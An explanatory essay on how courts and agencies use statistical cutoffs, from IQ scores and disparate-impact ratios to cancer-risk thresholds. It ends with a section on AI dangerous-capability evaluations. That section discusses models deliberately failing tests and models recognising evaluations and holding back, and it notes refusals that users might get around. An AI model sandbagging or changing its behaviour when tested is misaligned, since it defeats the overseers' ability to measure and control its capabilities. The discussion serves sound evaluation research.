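*Hall* warned that a flawed test, or a test given in a consistently flawed way, can produce similar scores again and again. Outdated scoring tables are one example. Average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, so a person who takes an old test is compared with a weaker group and scores too high. If s is the share of the error that all five tests have in common (measured by its variance, the square of the standard error), the standard error of the average is

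3 × √(s + (1 − s)/5)

| Share of error in common | Standard error of the average | 95% range | Rough chance that the true IQ is 70 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 72 to 77 | 0.03% |
| A quarter | 1.9 | 71 to 78 | 0.8% |
| Half | 2.3 | 70 to 79 | 2.4% |
| All | 3.0 | 69 to 81 | 6% |

More testing helps little if the errors repeat. When half the error variance is common to every test, taking 100 tests instead of five lowers the standard error only from 2.3 to 2.1. *Hall* warned that the same flaw could affect every test a person takes. Alito replied that this reasoning would also cast doubt on scores of 90 or 100. He would have judges discard tests that were given incorrectly, which works if someone can identify the flaw. An error of five or six points could also change the outcome for a score of 74, but not for a score of 100.

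The table nonetheless supports Alito on the narrow question of Smith's IQ. Even if the tests share all their random error, the chance that his true IQ is 70 or below is only about 6%. Other evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 15 to raise that chance above 50%. Trouble buying groceries is some evidence of a person's abilities, but it is probably not 15 times as common among people with an IQ below 70 as among those slightly above it.

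### What the other evidence is meant to prove

The Alabama trial judge had found that Smith's problems in daily life were severe enough that his actual functioning was lower than his scores implied. Alito argued that this was the reverse of the error in *Moore*, because the judge had used facts about the prisoner to lower the estimate of his IQ within the range, while the Texas judges had used them to raise it. He also argued that adaptive deficits are a separate requirement, so a court that uses them to prove low intelligence relieves the prisoner of part of his burden.

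Sotomayor replied that the judge had accepted the full error ranges and then considered a separate question, whether Smith's intellectual functioning was significantly below average. According to the main American manual of mental disorders, a person with an IQ above 70 may have such severe adaptive problems that he functions like someone with a lower score. Sotomayor treats the IQ score as a proxy for intellectual functioning that other evidence can show to be misleading, while Alito reads the law as making the score itself the requirement.

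Alabama's definition, "an IQ of 70 or below", supports Alito's position, but the state's appeal courts have also said that no single piece of evidence, such as an IQ score, is conclusive, which supports Sotomayor's. The finding for Smith is hard to defend as an estimate of his IQ, but much easier to defend as a judgement about how well he can reason and cope.

### The price of a further inquiry

Under *Hall* and *Moore*, an IQ score near the cutoff is a reason to look at more evidence. The score does not decide the case, whereas under a guard band, as in the hemp rules, a result within the margin of error decides it for one side. Looking at other evidence suits a test whose errors may repeat. A sixth IQ test could share the flaws of the first five, but any errors in a teacher's report from childhood would have different causes. The burden of the inquiry is also small compared with the harm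 of a mistaken execution.

The outcome is less predictable, however. Alito warned that such cases will become "battles of experts" in which a prisoner's life depends on which one the judge believes. Smith's trial judge admitted that the case largely came down to which expert to believe. An appeals court can overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong, so two prisoners with the same five scores could get opposite rulings from different judges, and both could stand. Sotomayor pointed out that Alito's clustering method also depends on an expert's judgement, but a composite would at least limit what the experts could argue about.

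It is also unclear when scores are high enough to end the inquiry. Alito imagined someone who had taken twelve tests, with ten scores in the 90s or at 100, one in the 80s and one of 71. Any sensible rule would treat the 71 as an outlier. At the hearing in December, Smith's lawyer gave no consistent answer about when a set of scores is conclusive. States can reduce the uncertainty by setting a second cutoff at 75, above which a court hears no further evidence, and Hall's lawyers did not challenge the states that had done so. But Smith had one score above 75 and four at or below it, and the Supreme Court has not said which score a state should compare with the cutoff.

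## Statistical significance and legal significance

An IQ score can be wrong because the same person might score differently on another day. An employer's hiring record can mislead even when every number is correct, because a fair process will sometimes select more people from one group by chance. Courts and agencies therefore have to decide when a gap between groups is large enough, or unlikely enough to arise by chance, to need explaining.

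### The four-fifths guideline

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this ban covers disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral requirement, such as a high-school diploma, screens out one group more than another and the employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted guidelines on how large a difference between groups matters.

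Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three rates are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 of the white rate, so only the American Indian rate falls below four-fifths.

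When the ratio is below 0.80, the agencies expect the employer to show that its selection method is valid, for example that test scores predict job performance. Such a ratio does not establish discrimination, and the agencies call the guideline a "rule of thumb" rather than a legal definition.

The agencies may also find adverse impact when the ratio of selection rates is above four-fifths, or decline to act when it is below. Suppose a ban on hiring people with arrest records would exclude 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, but the agencies would count this as adverse impact because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. Now suppose an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but the agencies would not act without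 more evidence because hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would make the Black selection rate higher.

### Two or three standard deviations

The rival test comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case about grand jury selection. Rodrigo Partida, who had been convicted in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county had kept Mexican-Americans like him off its grand juries. The Court compared the Mexican-American share of the county's population, 79.1%, with their share of the people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years, 39%.

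A footnote to the opinion turned this gap into a probability. Of the 870 people summoned, random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican-Americans, and the actual number was 339. The standard deviation, the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The shortfall of 349 is about 29 standard deviations. The Court remarked that a social scientist would doubt that selection was random if the gap in such a large sample exceeded "two or three standard deviations". Random selection produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about 5% of the time, and of more than three about 0.3%.

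The statistic in Partida's case created only a presumption of intentional discrimination, which Texas could have rebutted by explaining how the jury commissioners chose people. The state never called the commissioners to testify, and it lost. The dissenters objected that many residents were not eligible to serve. The majority answered that about 65% of people over 25 with some schooling were Mexican-American, which still leaves a gap of about 16 standard deviations.

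The choice of comparison group matters more when the gap is smaller. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided three months later, 15 of the 405 teachers a suburban district had hired over two years were Black. The shortfall was more than six standard deviations if the comparison was with the whole St. Louis area, where 15.4% of teachers were Black, but less than two if the city itself was excluded, which lowered the figure to 5.7%. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a decision on which area to use.

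### Why the two tests disagree

For two groups of applicants, the number of standard deviations is

(r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and r is the rate for everyone together. The table applies both tests to a small employer and a large one.

| Hired from each group | Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths guideline | Standard deviations | Two-standard-deviation test |
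|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20, 7 of 20 | 50%, 35% | 0.70 | Adverse impact | 0.96 | None shown |
| 500 of 1,000, 450 of 1,000 | 50%, 45% | 0.90 | None shown | 2.24 | Adverse impact |

The ratio measures the size of the gap and does not depend on the number of applicants. The number of standard deviations measures how hard it is to attribute the gap to chance, and it grows with the number of applicants even if the gap stays the same. If the small employer had 200 applicants from each group and its hiring rates were unchanged, its gap would be 3.0 standard deviations instead of 0.96.

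In small samples, the four-fifths rule is more likely to flag a chance difference, and the two-standard-deviation test is more likely to miss a real one. If an employer with 20 applicants from each group gives everyone a 50% chance, a given group will still fall below the four-fifths line about 23% of the time. If the chances are instead 50% and 35%, the two-standard-deviation test will miss the difference about five times in six. The agencies said they preferred the ratio because, with few selections, even a large real difference is unlikely to reach significance. Their remedy for small numbers is to combine several years of hiring data, which reduces both errors.

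With very large samples, a significance test can detect differences too small to matter much. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of Black police officers and 0.3% of white officers had failed a hair drug test. The ratio of their pass rates was about 0.99, but over eight years of tests the gap was roughly seven standard deviations. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was enough to show disparate impact and that the officers did not have to show that the gap was large in practice. The ruling is easier to accept because officers who failed could lose their jobs, and Black officers failed more than four times as often, which is hard to see from the ratio of pass rates.

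### Enforcement since the 2025 order

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed all federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money.

The Justice Department then turned to hiring. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) told the EEOC that the 1978 guidelines were unconstitutional, though still in effect. It argued that almost every hiring method affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to hire by race to avoid a disparity. It also objected to the burden of justifying a method, since one kind of validation study needs 34 "essential"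 pieces of documentation. On its reading, a court should presume that background checks and aptitude tests are related to the job, and find a violation only if the circumstances point strongly to intentional discrimination.

The concern about incentives has some force, because an employer can meet a cutoff on outcomes by adjusting the outcomes, but that does not mean Title VII requires signs of intent. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former EEOC leaders accused the department of relying on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo opinion in a 2009 case and ignoring how the majority had reconciled the two kinds of claim. The lawyers accept that statistics can still help prove intent, which is how the Court used them in *Castaneda*.

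Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted in October to withdraw its 2012 advice on applicants with criminal histories. The EEOC's own example about arrest records concerned the same subject.

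National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, in November 2026, effective January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the plan has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII, so workers and state agencies could still sue, and judges could still consult the four-fifths ratio. But employers would lose the closest thing they have to a published threshold below which they could expect government scrutiny.

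### Matrixx and the missing significance test

A company facing bad news might prefer a strict statistical cutoff because it could then ignore any evidence that fell short of it. Matrixx Initiatives made Zicam, a nasal cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales. Between 1999 and 2003, doctors and researchers told the company about patients who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and several users sued. The company meanwhile forecast strong growth and publicly called any suggestion of a link "completely unfounded and misleading". After a television programme reported the problem in February 2004, the share price fell by almost a quarter, and investors sued for securities fraud.

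In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that reports of users losing their sense of smell after taking its cold remedy could not matter to investors because they were too few to be statistically significant. Under securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that doctors and the Food and Drug Administration often act on evidence that is not statistically significant. They consider how soon the symptom followed the drug, whether it returned when the patient took the drug again, and whether a biological mechanism is plausible. If regulators might act on such evidence, a reasonable investor would want to know about it.

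Statistically significant evidence can be impossible to obtain for rare side effects. If a drug doubles the risk of an illness from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers also cannot ethically give people a product to test whether it destroys their sense of smell.

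The Court did not require companies to disclose every complaint. Some users of any popular product will fall ill by coincidence, so a count of reports alone is usually not enough, and their source, content and context matter. Here several medical professionals had made similar reports, earlier research had linked zinc, Zicam's active ingredient, to loss of smell, and the product was central to Matrixx's business. Securities law also imposes no general duty to disclose all material facts, but Matrixx had to disclose the reports because its optimistic statements would be misleading without them.

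The decision fits the cost formula for acting on uncertain evidence. If there is a 20% chance that regulators or lawsuits will remove a product that earns 70% of a company's sales, the expected loss is about 14% of revenue. Investors have reason to care about that risk long before its probability reaches 50%, and longer still before the evidence is strong enough for a scientist to announce a finding. The ruling only let the investors' case go forward, so they still had to prove it.

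### Ethyl and danger before harm

A person harmed by Zicam can at least notice the harm, but in the early 1970s nobody could tell whether lead from car exhaust had poisoned a particular child, because children also took in lead from food, water and paint. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the EPA first had to prove actual harm.

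In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington voted five to four to uphold the EPA's order to reduce lead in gasoline. Judge J. Skelly Wright held that "endanger" means threaten, so the EPA did not have to prove that harm had occurred. He treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" could be enough. For example, a 1% chance of injuring a million children and a 10% chance of injuring 100,000 both come to 10,000 expected injuries.

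No single study proved the EPA's case. The agency had estimates of how much airborne lead the body absorbs, surveys comparing blood lead in people with different exposure, and evidence that young children swallow dust. Some of the surveys conflicted. Wright allowed the agency to rely on the evidence as a whole and to draw conclusions from suspected but unproven relationships. The dissenting judges thought that several weak studies did not add up to a strong one. Combining weak studies can mislead if they share a bias, as IQ tests with outdated scoring tables do, but the EPA's three kinds of evidence had different weaknesses.

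Congress endorsed Wright's reading in 1977 by changing the test to whether emissions "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. Later data also supported the decision. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37%, closely tracking the decline in the use of leaded petrol.

### The benzene decision

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, fared worse with benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although its evidence of leukaemia came mostly from workers exposed to much higher levels. The agency reasoned that because no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, the law required the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

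In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA must first find that existing conditions pose a "significant" risk. He argued that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, since people accept the risks of driving and breathing city air. OSHA had to show that exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk.

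Stevens wrote, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left OSHA to choose a figure between the two.

The two examples are closer than they look because they use different units. Someone who takes five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion per drink, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 8,000, or one-eighth of the one-in-a-thousand risk. A numerical risk cutoff is hard to interpret unless the rule also states the period and amount of exposure.

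Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the plurality had added a requirement Congress had not written, and that it would leave workers unprotected whenever scientists could not measure the risk. OSHA responded by estimating the risk, and in 1987 it again adopted the limit of 1 part per million. It calculated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, against about 10 at the new limit. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposure above 1 part per million during the nine-year delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths.

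OSHA has treated a risk of one in a thousand as a benchmark for significance ever since, although Stevens gave it only as an example. The agency must also show a significant risk for each chemical it regulates. In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit threw out an entire rule setting limits for 428 substances, largely because OSHA had not done so.

### From high doses to low ones

Scientists calculate figures like these by extrapolating from doses they can study to the lower doses people receive. Suppose researchers give 50 rats 100 units of a chemical a day, and 10 more of them develop tumours than in an untreated group. The extra risk at that dose is 20%. If people receive 0.1 units, a thousandth of that dose, researchers would expect to need about 5,000 rats at the lower dose to see one extra tumour. They therefore choose a curve and use it to estimate the risk at low doses.

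If risk follows a straight line through zero, a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk, but if it follows a squared curve, the same dose carries a millionth. A threshold curve assumes that the body can completely repair or remove small amounts. All three curves can pass through the same experimental result.

| Assumed curve | Extra risk at 0.1 units | Dose with an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 |
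|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 in 10,000 | 0.005 units |
| Squared | 2 in 10 million | 0.7 units |
| Threshold at 1 unit | None | About 1 unit |

The risk at 0.1 units differs a thousandfold between the straight line and the squared curve, and the dose that meets the cutoff differs about 140-fold. Testing more rats at the high dose would make the 20% figure more precise but would not show which curve is right. Data at intermediate doses help, as does knowing how the chemical acts. The usual argument for a straight line is that the chemical damages DNA, while a chemical that causes tumours only by killing cells may well have a threshold.

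American regulators generally use the straight line unless they have good evidence against it. They often also use the upper end of the confidence interval for its slope, and assume that people are at least as sensitive as the animals tested. These choices give the public a safety margin, but nobody knows how far the estimated risk lies above the true one.

### Proposition 65

California's voters turned a risk estimate into a legal cutoff in 1986 by passing Proposition 65. The law requires a business with at least ten employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to a chemical on the state's list of causes of cancer or reproductive harm. Exposure to a carcinogen is exempt if it poses "no significant risk", assuming lifetime exposure. The state's regulations generally set the cutoff at one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed for 70 years.

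A risk at that level is too small to observe. About 40,000 of every 100,000 Americans develop cancer at some point, and the chance variation in that number has a standard deviation of about 155, so one additional case would be undetectable. The cutoff therefore applies to a model's estimate, and the choice of curve can decide whether a business has to post a warning. In the example above, exposure to 0.1 units would require a warning under the straight line, which puts the risk at 20 times the cutoff, but not under the squared curve, which puts it at a fiftieth of the cutoff.

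The state eases the difficulty by publishing a permitted daily amount for many carcinogens. A business whose exposures fall below that amount needs no further study. For a chemical without a published amount, the business must prove that its exposure falls within the exemption, and a private citizen can sue the business for penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Many businesses prefer to post a warning without measuring exposure.

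Roasting coffee creates acrylamide, which California lists as a carcinogen, and a cup typically contains several times the 0.2 micrograms a day that the state allows without a warning. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had not proved they qualified for an exemption and would have to warn customers. The state then examined the evidence on coffee as a whole, which did not show that drinking it causes cancer, and in 2019 it adopted a rule exempting the chemicals that form in roasting and brewing. In 2025 a federal judge barred the state from requiring cancer warnings for acrylamide in food, ruling that the science was too disputed for the government to compel businesses to give them.

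An unnecessary warning does little harm compared with an unnecessary ban, but it still does some. A shopper who sees the same notice on a car park, a restaurant and a tin of paint cannot tell from the notices which exposure is a thousand times worse than the others.

### Reviewing an agency that admits uncertainty

Judges usually ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained how it got from that evidence to the rule. They do not rerun the models. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court said that judges must be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Nuclear regulators had assumed that buried waste would release no radiation after a repository was sealed. They had disclosed the uncertainty and offset this assumption with cautious ones elsewhere, and the Court accepted it.

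Stevens gave OSHA similar latitude in the benzene case. The agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers, provided a body of reputable scientific thought supported those assumptions. But it still had to find that the risk was significant, even when the evidence was uncertain.

Some courts have examined the statistical evidence more closely. In 1983 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned a ban on formaldehyde foam insulation, partly because the regulator had based a precise estimate of cancer risk on one experiment with 240 rats. The statute required substantial evidence, and the judges thought a single study of that size could not support such precision. The regulator would probably have done better to publish a wide range of estimates and explain why it acted on the upper part.

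An agency also loses its latitude if it ignores its own scientific conclusions. In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), the EPA had concluded that chloroform, a byproduct of chlorinating water, probably causes cancer only above a threshold dose. It still set its health goal at zero, as the straight-line model implies, while it waited for further review. The appeals court in Washington set the goal aside because Congress had told the agency to use the best available science.

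Scientific uncertainty does not automatically excuse regulators from acting. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because of remaining doubts about climate science. The Supreme Court held that some uncertainty was not a sufficient reason. The EPA had to decide whether the gases endangered the public, or explain why the uncertainty was too profound for it to make a reasoned judgement.

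## What dangerous-capability evaluations can show

OSHA could count leukaemia cases among workers who had breathed benzene, but AI developers have to judge whether a model could help cause a catastrophe before one happens. They rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can, for example, break into a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers compare the results with thresholds in their own safety policies and add safeguards if they judge that a model has crossed one.

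### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest dangerous-capability evaluations. The tester asks the model exam-style questions about virology or network security and counts the right answers. The score measures the model's knowledge. A person needs such knowledge to do harm, but it is seldom enough.

Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and let it work alone. One of them, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the results for successive models.

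| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model, and other specialists grade what they produce. Anthropic ran such an exercise for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. According to the system card (the safety document Anthropic publishes with each model), quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), participants had 16 hours for a task about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would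 have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 in an earlier exercise with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Of the 32 participants, 27 believed they could not have finished in time without the model, but there was no comparison group working without it to test that belief.

Uplift trials supply the missing comparison group. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In summer 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Pooling the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have made success about a quarter less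 likely or more than doubled it, so the trial does not establish whether AI gave "significant" help.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and stronger ones were available when the results came out. Anthropic (2026) makes the same criticism of a wet-lab trial it supported.

Trials finish sooner when the task takes hours. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an AI model, so the result doesn't show how much either one helps compared with having none. The trial used only one task, so recruiting more people would make the 1.8 estimate more precise but wouldn't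 show whether it holds for other work.

### What a clean record proves

If a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is p, the chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. When every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n for more than a few dozen attempts.

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
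|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A tester needs 299 trials without a success to show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1%. An inspector would have had to test the same number of plants under the 2019 hemp rule. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%, but ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. Supporting the 5% figure takes 59 trials without a success.

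Whether 1% is low enough depends partly on how many attempts an attacker can make. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that several widely cited findings that a model lacks a capability rest on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. The paper treats a finding of absence as a hypothesis test. The tester sets a safety threshold, assumes the model's success rate is at least that high, and declares the capability absent only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

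Requiring a tester to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less than 1% of the time puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. The tester needs enough trials to give a safe model a fair chance of passing. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a success rate one-tenth of the threshold, yet it will fail a test that allows no successes in 299 trials about 26% of the time. Allowing one success raises the number of trials to 473, and the same model then passes 92% of the time.

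Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which they find can reduce the number of trials by up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. The tester updates a likelihood ratio after every attempt. If the ratio compares a success rate of 0.1% with one of 1%, each failure multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% success rate and a 20% chance of wrongly refusing one with a 0.1% rate, testing can stop when the ratio reaches 16, which takes 307 failures in a row. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 473 to meet both limits.

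Testing for several capabilities takes even more trials. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each at exactly the 1% threshold, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each one, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 40%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten, which raises the requirement for each capability from 299 clean trials to 528.

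### Correlated attempts

These numbers all assume independent trials. A tester with only 30 tasks may run each one ten times and report 300 trials, but a model that doesn't know how to do a task will probably fail it all ten times. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts at each task and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results.

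| Correlation between attempts at one task | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound after 300 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Adding new tasks improves an evaluation far more than repeating old ones, because repeated attempts share the flaws of the original task. But thirty puzzles by one author may all depend on the same few techniques, and the correction for repeated attempts does not account for that.

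### Errors that more trials cannot reduce

Some errors affect the whole evaluation at once. Let q be the chance that something hides a capability on every trial, such as a broken tool or a model that deliberately fails. A model that could succeed 1% of the time then produces a clean record with probability

q + (1 − q) × 0.99^n

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a test cannot detect a dangerous model's capability at all, and that otherwise each trial has a 1% chance of revealing it. The model then has about a 14% chance of a clean record after 299 trials, and that chance never falls below 10%, however many more are run. A clean record is therefore at most ten times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. A tester who started at even odds would still have to put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 9% or more. DNA evidence has the same limit, because testing more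 sites does not reduce the chance that somebody swapped the tubes.

Weak elicitation is the most common reason for a large q. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, including the tools and instructions it gets and how long it may work. Anterola and colleagues report that on The Last Ones, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the attack at 100 million tokens might do so at a billion. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test on the ordinary version may measure refusals that a user might find a way around. Developers can instead test a version with less safety training.

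A developer that wants to stay below its threshold benefits from weak elicitation, just as a grower with a borderline crop benefits from an imprecise laboratory. Outsiders can check whether elicitation was weak only if they know the test's budget and setup or can run the test themselves.

Scoring errors can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. If the grader recognises only half of the real successes, this doubles the upper bound on the model's success rate after a run with no recorded successes. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes, even a model that always fails has only a 5% chance of finishing 299 trials with no recorded successes. Testers can have a person check each apparent success, but they seldom have time to check every failure.

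There is also a gap between the test and the harm. The simulated network gives the model a fixed way in, whereas a real attacker has to find one, and the model's success rate in the simulation does not estimate how often it would succeed against a company that is defending itself. The gap is wider in biology because nobody can ethically make the weapon to see whether the model's advice works. Testers instead measure knowledge, planning and single laboratory steps, then judge how much of the path to a weapon those steps cover.

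A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. When Anthropic audited the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, it used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript. The judge concluded that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The system card gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, an objection raised in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). These were audits of conduct, so 43% is not an estimate of q in a capability test. But a model that can tell when it is being tested could hold back in a capability test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists both undetected test recognition and stronger covert abilities than expected among its limitations.

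### Models that outgrow the test

Tests also become less informative when a model succeeds at almost every task, because the results show that its limit is high but give little indication of where it is. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted the set of tasks.

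In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend, information from Anthropic and the model's poor choices on a more open-ended task.

By November METR had added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding, where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue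 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results on such tasks depend on graders' opinions, so as the tasks a computer can check run out, more of the evidence will have the weaknesses of expert judgement.

The measurement also depends on uncertain estimates of how long people take to complete each task. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that a systematic error in those estimates as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That equals nearly five months of progress if horizons double every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot. Running the models more times would not reveal such an error. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more robust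 than any single horizon estimate.

Equal steps in time horizon are not equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule with a cutoff in hours would need to account for this.

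### Acting without an answer

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to applying stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold. In May 2025 the company activated the safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, although it had not established this. The safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) and protection against theft of the model.

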